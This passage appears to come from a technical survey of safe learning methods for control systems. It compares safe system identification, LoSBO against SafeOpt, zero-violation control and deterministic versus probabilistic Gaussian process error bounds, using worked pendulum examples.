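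The algorithm picks the lowest-cost safe starting state. If that state is a linear combination of earlier ones, measuring from it would reveal nothing new, so the algorithm shifts it slightly towards a safe state that is not such a combination. After n linearly independent starts, the observations determine A exactly. If every safe start is a linear combination of earlier ones and several matrices still fit the observations, the algorithm stops and reports that safe learning is impossible. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that no other method could learn A safely in that case, and that n measurements are enough whenever safe learning is possible.

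Their smallest example has two state variables, both of which must stay between 1 and 3. The diagonal entries of A lie between 1 and 2, and its off-diagonal entries lie between 0 and 1. The true A has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

1. At first, the only safe start is (1, 1). Any larger start could push a coordinate above 3, because a row of A might be (2, 1) or (1, 2).
2. The system moves from (1, 1) to (1, 2). The entries of the first row therefore add up to 1, which is possible only for (1, 0). The entries of the second row add up to 2, so that row is (t, 2 − t) for some t between 0 and 1.
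3. The start (1.5, 1) is now safe, because the second coordinate will be 2 + 0.5t, which is at most 2.5. The experimenter observes 2.5, so t = 1 and the matrix is known.

A plan fixed in advance would have failed, since it could only have repeated the first measurement.

Changing the first row to (2, 1) makes safe learning impossible. The system then moves from (1, 1) to (3, 2), which reveals the first row but does not determine t. With that row, any start other than (1, 1) takes the first coordinate above 3. The experimenter can never learn t without breaking the limit, and the algorithm reports this after one measurement.

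Using observations as they arrive also lowers the cost of learning. In 100 random systems with four state variables, the algorithm identified the matrix in four measurements each time, as the theorem guarantees. The total cost of the starts averaged −1.22, against −0.77 for a method that chose all its starts in advance. Lower is better, and the cost can be negative because it is a weighted sum of the coordinates.

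These results assume exact observations. The linear program still describes the safe starts exactly under bounded measurement noise and bounded disturbances, but with noise a range of matrices will usually remain.

### Replacing the norm by a slope

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) uses the bound from the pendulum example to tune controllers. Fiedler and colleagues designed it in response to the failures of SafeOpt with invalid confidence bands. LoSBO keeps SafeOpt's limit L on the slope of the performance score but replaces the norm bound with a hard limit E on the measurement error. After a trial at setting x with measured score y, it adds to the safe set every setting x′ with

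y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between settings and h is the safety threshold. SafeOpt enlarges its safe set in the same way, but with the lower edge of the confidence band in place of y − E.

The safety theorem guarantees that LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting if the limits E and L are correct and the initial settings are safe. This holds because the true score at x is at least y − E, and the score at any x′ added to the safe set is lower by at most L·d(x, x′), so the score at x′ is at least h. Each enlargement of the safe set therefore adds only safe settings.

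LoSBO still fits a Gaussian process, but only to decide which of the safe settings to try next. A wrong kernel, length scale or β can waste trials without making any of them unsafe. Unlike in SafeOpt, engineers can therefore adjust β freely, even during a run.

On the same 100 test functions as before, LoSBO made no unsafe trials:

| Method | Unsafe runs | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
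|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

LoSBO did best on all three measures, so the deterministic guarantee did not reduce performance on these functions. It could explore with the optimistic β = 2, which is harmless here. However, Fiedler and colleagues computed the slope limit L from the true functions and added 10%. The zero in the first column therefore confirms the theorem, but it does not show how LoSBO would do with an engineer's estimate of L.

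They also set E to twice the largest possible error. If E equaled that error, LoSBO might try a setting whose true score is just above the threshold, and an error could then push the reading below it. The setting would be safe, but the operator would see an apparent violation and might trigger an emergency stop. Doubling E prevents these false alarms but shrinks the safe set.

LoSBO loses SafeOpt's guarantee that exploration eventually finds the best setting it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that there are unusual functions on which LoSBO explores badly, although they saw none in their experiments. LoSBO also needs a grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters. Each trial certifies a ball of settings around it as safe, so a variant of LoSBO avoids the grid by searching inside each ball separately.

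### Using only the last instant

Learning the whole system may be unnecessary if the controller only has to be safe now. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* considers continuous-time systems of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where f is unknown apart from being Lipschitz continuous and bounded on bounded sets. If the controller knows only the current state, it cannot guarantee safety at the boundary of the safe set, even if it knows g. Whatever input it chooses, some f would push the state out.

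But an arbitrarily short history is enough. The last rate of change is f(x) plus the effect of the last input. Since f changes continuously along the trajectory, it will be almost the same an instant later, so the controller only has to work out how to change the input.

For example, suppose a rod near its limit is tilting outwards at 0.8 degrees per second under an input of 0.1. The function f is unknown, but one unit of input is known to change the rate by between 0.5 and 2 degrees per second. To make the rod return at 0.2 degrees per second or more, the controller has to reduce the rate by at least 1 degree per second. Lowering the input by 2 units, to −1.9, is enough even if the motor is as weak as these bounds allow. If the motor is as strong as they allow, the rod returns at 3.2 degrees per second.

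The method needs no estimate of f and no more history for a system with many state variables than for one with few. The remaining assumptions are demanding:

- The designer knows in which directions the inputs act, including their signs, and has upper and lower limits on their strengths.
- The inputs can directly change every state variable. A pendulum with angle and speed as its state fails this condition, because torque changes the speed at once but the angle only later.
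- The input can be as large as the correction requires. With a motor limit of 1, the correction in the example is impossible. A designer can start correcting earlier, but how early depends on how large f can be, so the designer again needs a numerical limit on f.
- The controller can measure the rate of change accurately. If it computes the rate from two angle readings taken a millisecond apart, each with an error of up to 0.01 degrees, the rate can be wrong by 20 degrees per second.

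### What the last 5% costs

A Gaussian process can have a deterministic band too. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, derive a probabilistic and a deterministic bound from the same data, so the two show directly what certainty costs. The prediction at a point is a weighted sum of the readings, with weights w_i. Its error is at most

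σ√(B² − c) + noise term

The first part is the error that would remain without noise. B is the RKHS norm bound, and c is a number computed from the readings that limits how much of the norm is left for surprises elsewhere. The two bounds differ only in the noise term:

- Deterministic: E·Σ|w_i|, which allows every error to have its largest size and the worst sign.
- Probabilistic: E·√(2 ln(2/δ)·Σw_i²), which uses the fact that independent errors with mean zero tend to cancel.

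If 100 readings have equal weights of 1/100, the deterministic noise term is E and the probabilistic one, with δ = 0.05, is 0.27E. With a single reading, the probabilistic term would be 2.7E, and the deterministic bound is narrower for up to seven readings. Both bounds depend on B, so removing δ still leaves the assumption that engineers find hardest to justify.

The probabilistic bound also holds only at each point separately. Reed and colleagues take its largest width over a region, but that alone does not make the bound hold jointly for all points in the region.

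The difference in width can decide whether there is a certificate at all. Suppose the weak-motor pendulum has no friction but an unknown constant offset d:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + d

The designer can guarantee only that the sensor error is at most 0.6 degrees. The actual errors never exceed 0.05 degrees, and the true offset is 0. In 100 measurements of the offset, every reading is within 0.05 degrees of zero, and the average is 0.

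Every offset d between −0.55 and 0.55 still fits the data. Even at full force, the rod eventually falls from every tilt above −0.25 degrees if d is 0.55, and from every tilt below 0.25 degrees if d is −0.55. Every starting tilt therefore leads to a fall under at least one offset that fits, so the deterministic method cannot certify any starting tilt. The probabilistic bound puts d within 0.16 of the average, which certifies tilts up to about 1.7 degrees with probability at least 95%. As with the unknown growth factor, the bound has to hold at only one point here.

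Reed and colleagues combine their error bounds with barrier functions for random systems to compute a lower bound on the probability that a system stays safe. In the example, the best lower bound the deterministic method could give was 0%. Every probability is at least 0%, so this result doesn't show whether the system will fail. The real motor could hold the rod forever at any tilt up to 2.5 degrees.

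Most of the loss in this example occurs because the designer allows for larger errors than those that occur. If the errors were spread evenly over the full range of ±0.6, the highest and lowest errors in 100 readings would nearly always be close to those limits. The offsets that fit every reading would then span only about 0.024 degrees on average, far less than the probabilistic band.

The deterministic method also protects against errors that averaging does not remove. If the sensor has a constant bias of 0.3 degrees, the probabilistic band misses the true offset in practically every data set. The deterministic range still contains the offset because the bias is within the 0.6-degree limit.

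### Who vouches for the limits?

The deterministic guarantee still depends on L and E, which nobody has proved. If a designer is only 90% sure of L, calling the guarantee deterministic does not make the designer any surer that the machine is safe. The pendulum with the wrong L shows how badly such a certificate can fail. Confidence bands have the same problem, because they need a norm bound or a prior in addition to δ, so it is more useful to compare the assumptions behind each guarantee.

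The slope and noise limits have an advantage here because an engineer can check their physical meaning. A slope limit bounds how sensitive one quantity is to another, and a noise limit bounds how far off a sensor can be. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge in each case whether the limits are credible. Like the RKHS norm, L cannot be estimated on the real machine when no failure is acceptable.

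A slope limit can still be hard to find. In the earlier tuning example, the policy is u = −px and the score is minus the size of the tilt after 100 steps, starting from 1 degree. At p = 0.15, where the pendulum is unstable, the score changes at a rate of about 12,500 per unit of p. At the edge of stability, p = 0.2, the rate is 100. If the threshold is a score of −1, a slope limit of 12,500 would let LoSBO move only 0.00008 from a first trial at p = 0.25, while a limit of 100 would let it move 0.01.

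A slope limit of 100 is enough because, unlike an RKHS norm, it only has to hold among safe settings. The score has to pass the threshold on the way from a safe setting to an unsafe one, and the limit applies up to that point. But the engineer has to know this limit, and no data sheet lists the slope of a score after 100 steps. The reply to the sceptic is therefore more convincing for a sensor or a motor than for a performance score.

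Limiting the noise is a different problem, because Gaussian noise is unbounded. If the limit is set at five standard deviations, each reading has about a one in 1.7 million chance of exceeding it. Over a million readings, the chance that at least one does is 44%, so the guarantee again has a failure probability δ. Reed and colleagues argue that bounded noise is often the more accurate model, because engineers filter out outliers and physical systems cannot jump arbitrarily far in one step.

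### Staying inside or converging

None of these methods guarantees convergence to a target point. LoSBO's theorem concerns controller settings, so its guarantee about the state depends on what the score measures. The one-step method of Ahmadi and colleagues guarantees less than invariance, since the state only has to be in the safety region after one step, before the experimenter resets the system. This weaker requirement lets the method learn about unstable systems. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, states that the method needs no stability assumption.

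Ahmadi and colleagues guarantee that the state never leaves the safety region over trajectories of unlimited length, but they assume that every matrix in the prior set is stable, and therefore that the state converges to the origin. They show that this assumption is nearly unavoidable. If the safety region is bounded and the set of safe starting states has nonzero volume, no matrix in the prior set can make the state grow exponentially. Even for a known matrix, deciding whether the trajectory from a given starting state stays safe forever is computationally intractable in general, so they compute only a subset of the safe starting states. For almost every matrix, one trajectory from a random starting state in that subset is enough to learn the system.

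The zero-violation method ensures invariance and also brings the state back from outside, with the barrier function rising at a guaranteed minimum rate. The state converges to a set within which the original controller is unrestricted.

A designer who knows enough about the target can also use hard limits to prove convergence to a point. In the friction example, g is zero at upright by symmetry, so with L = 0.1 its magnitude is at most 0.1|x|. Under the policy u = −0.7x, each step shrinks a small tilt to at most 0.6 times its size, so the rod converges to upright for every g within the limit, without any data. If the designer knows only that g at upright lies within ±0.05, the same calculation guarantees a final tilt of at most 0.125 degrees. This uncertainty hardly affects the set that keeps the rod from falling, but it prevents the calculation from guaranteeing exact convergence.
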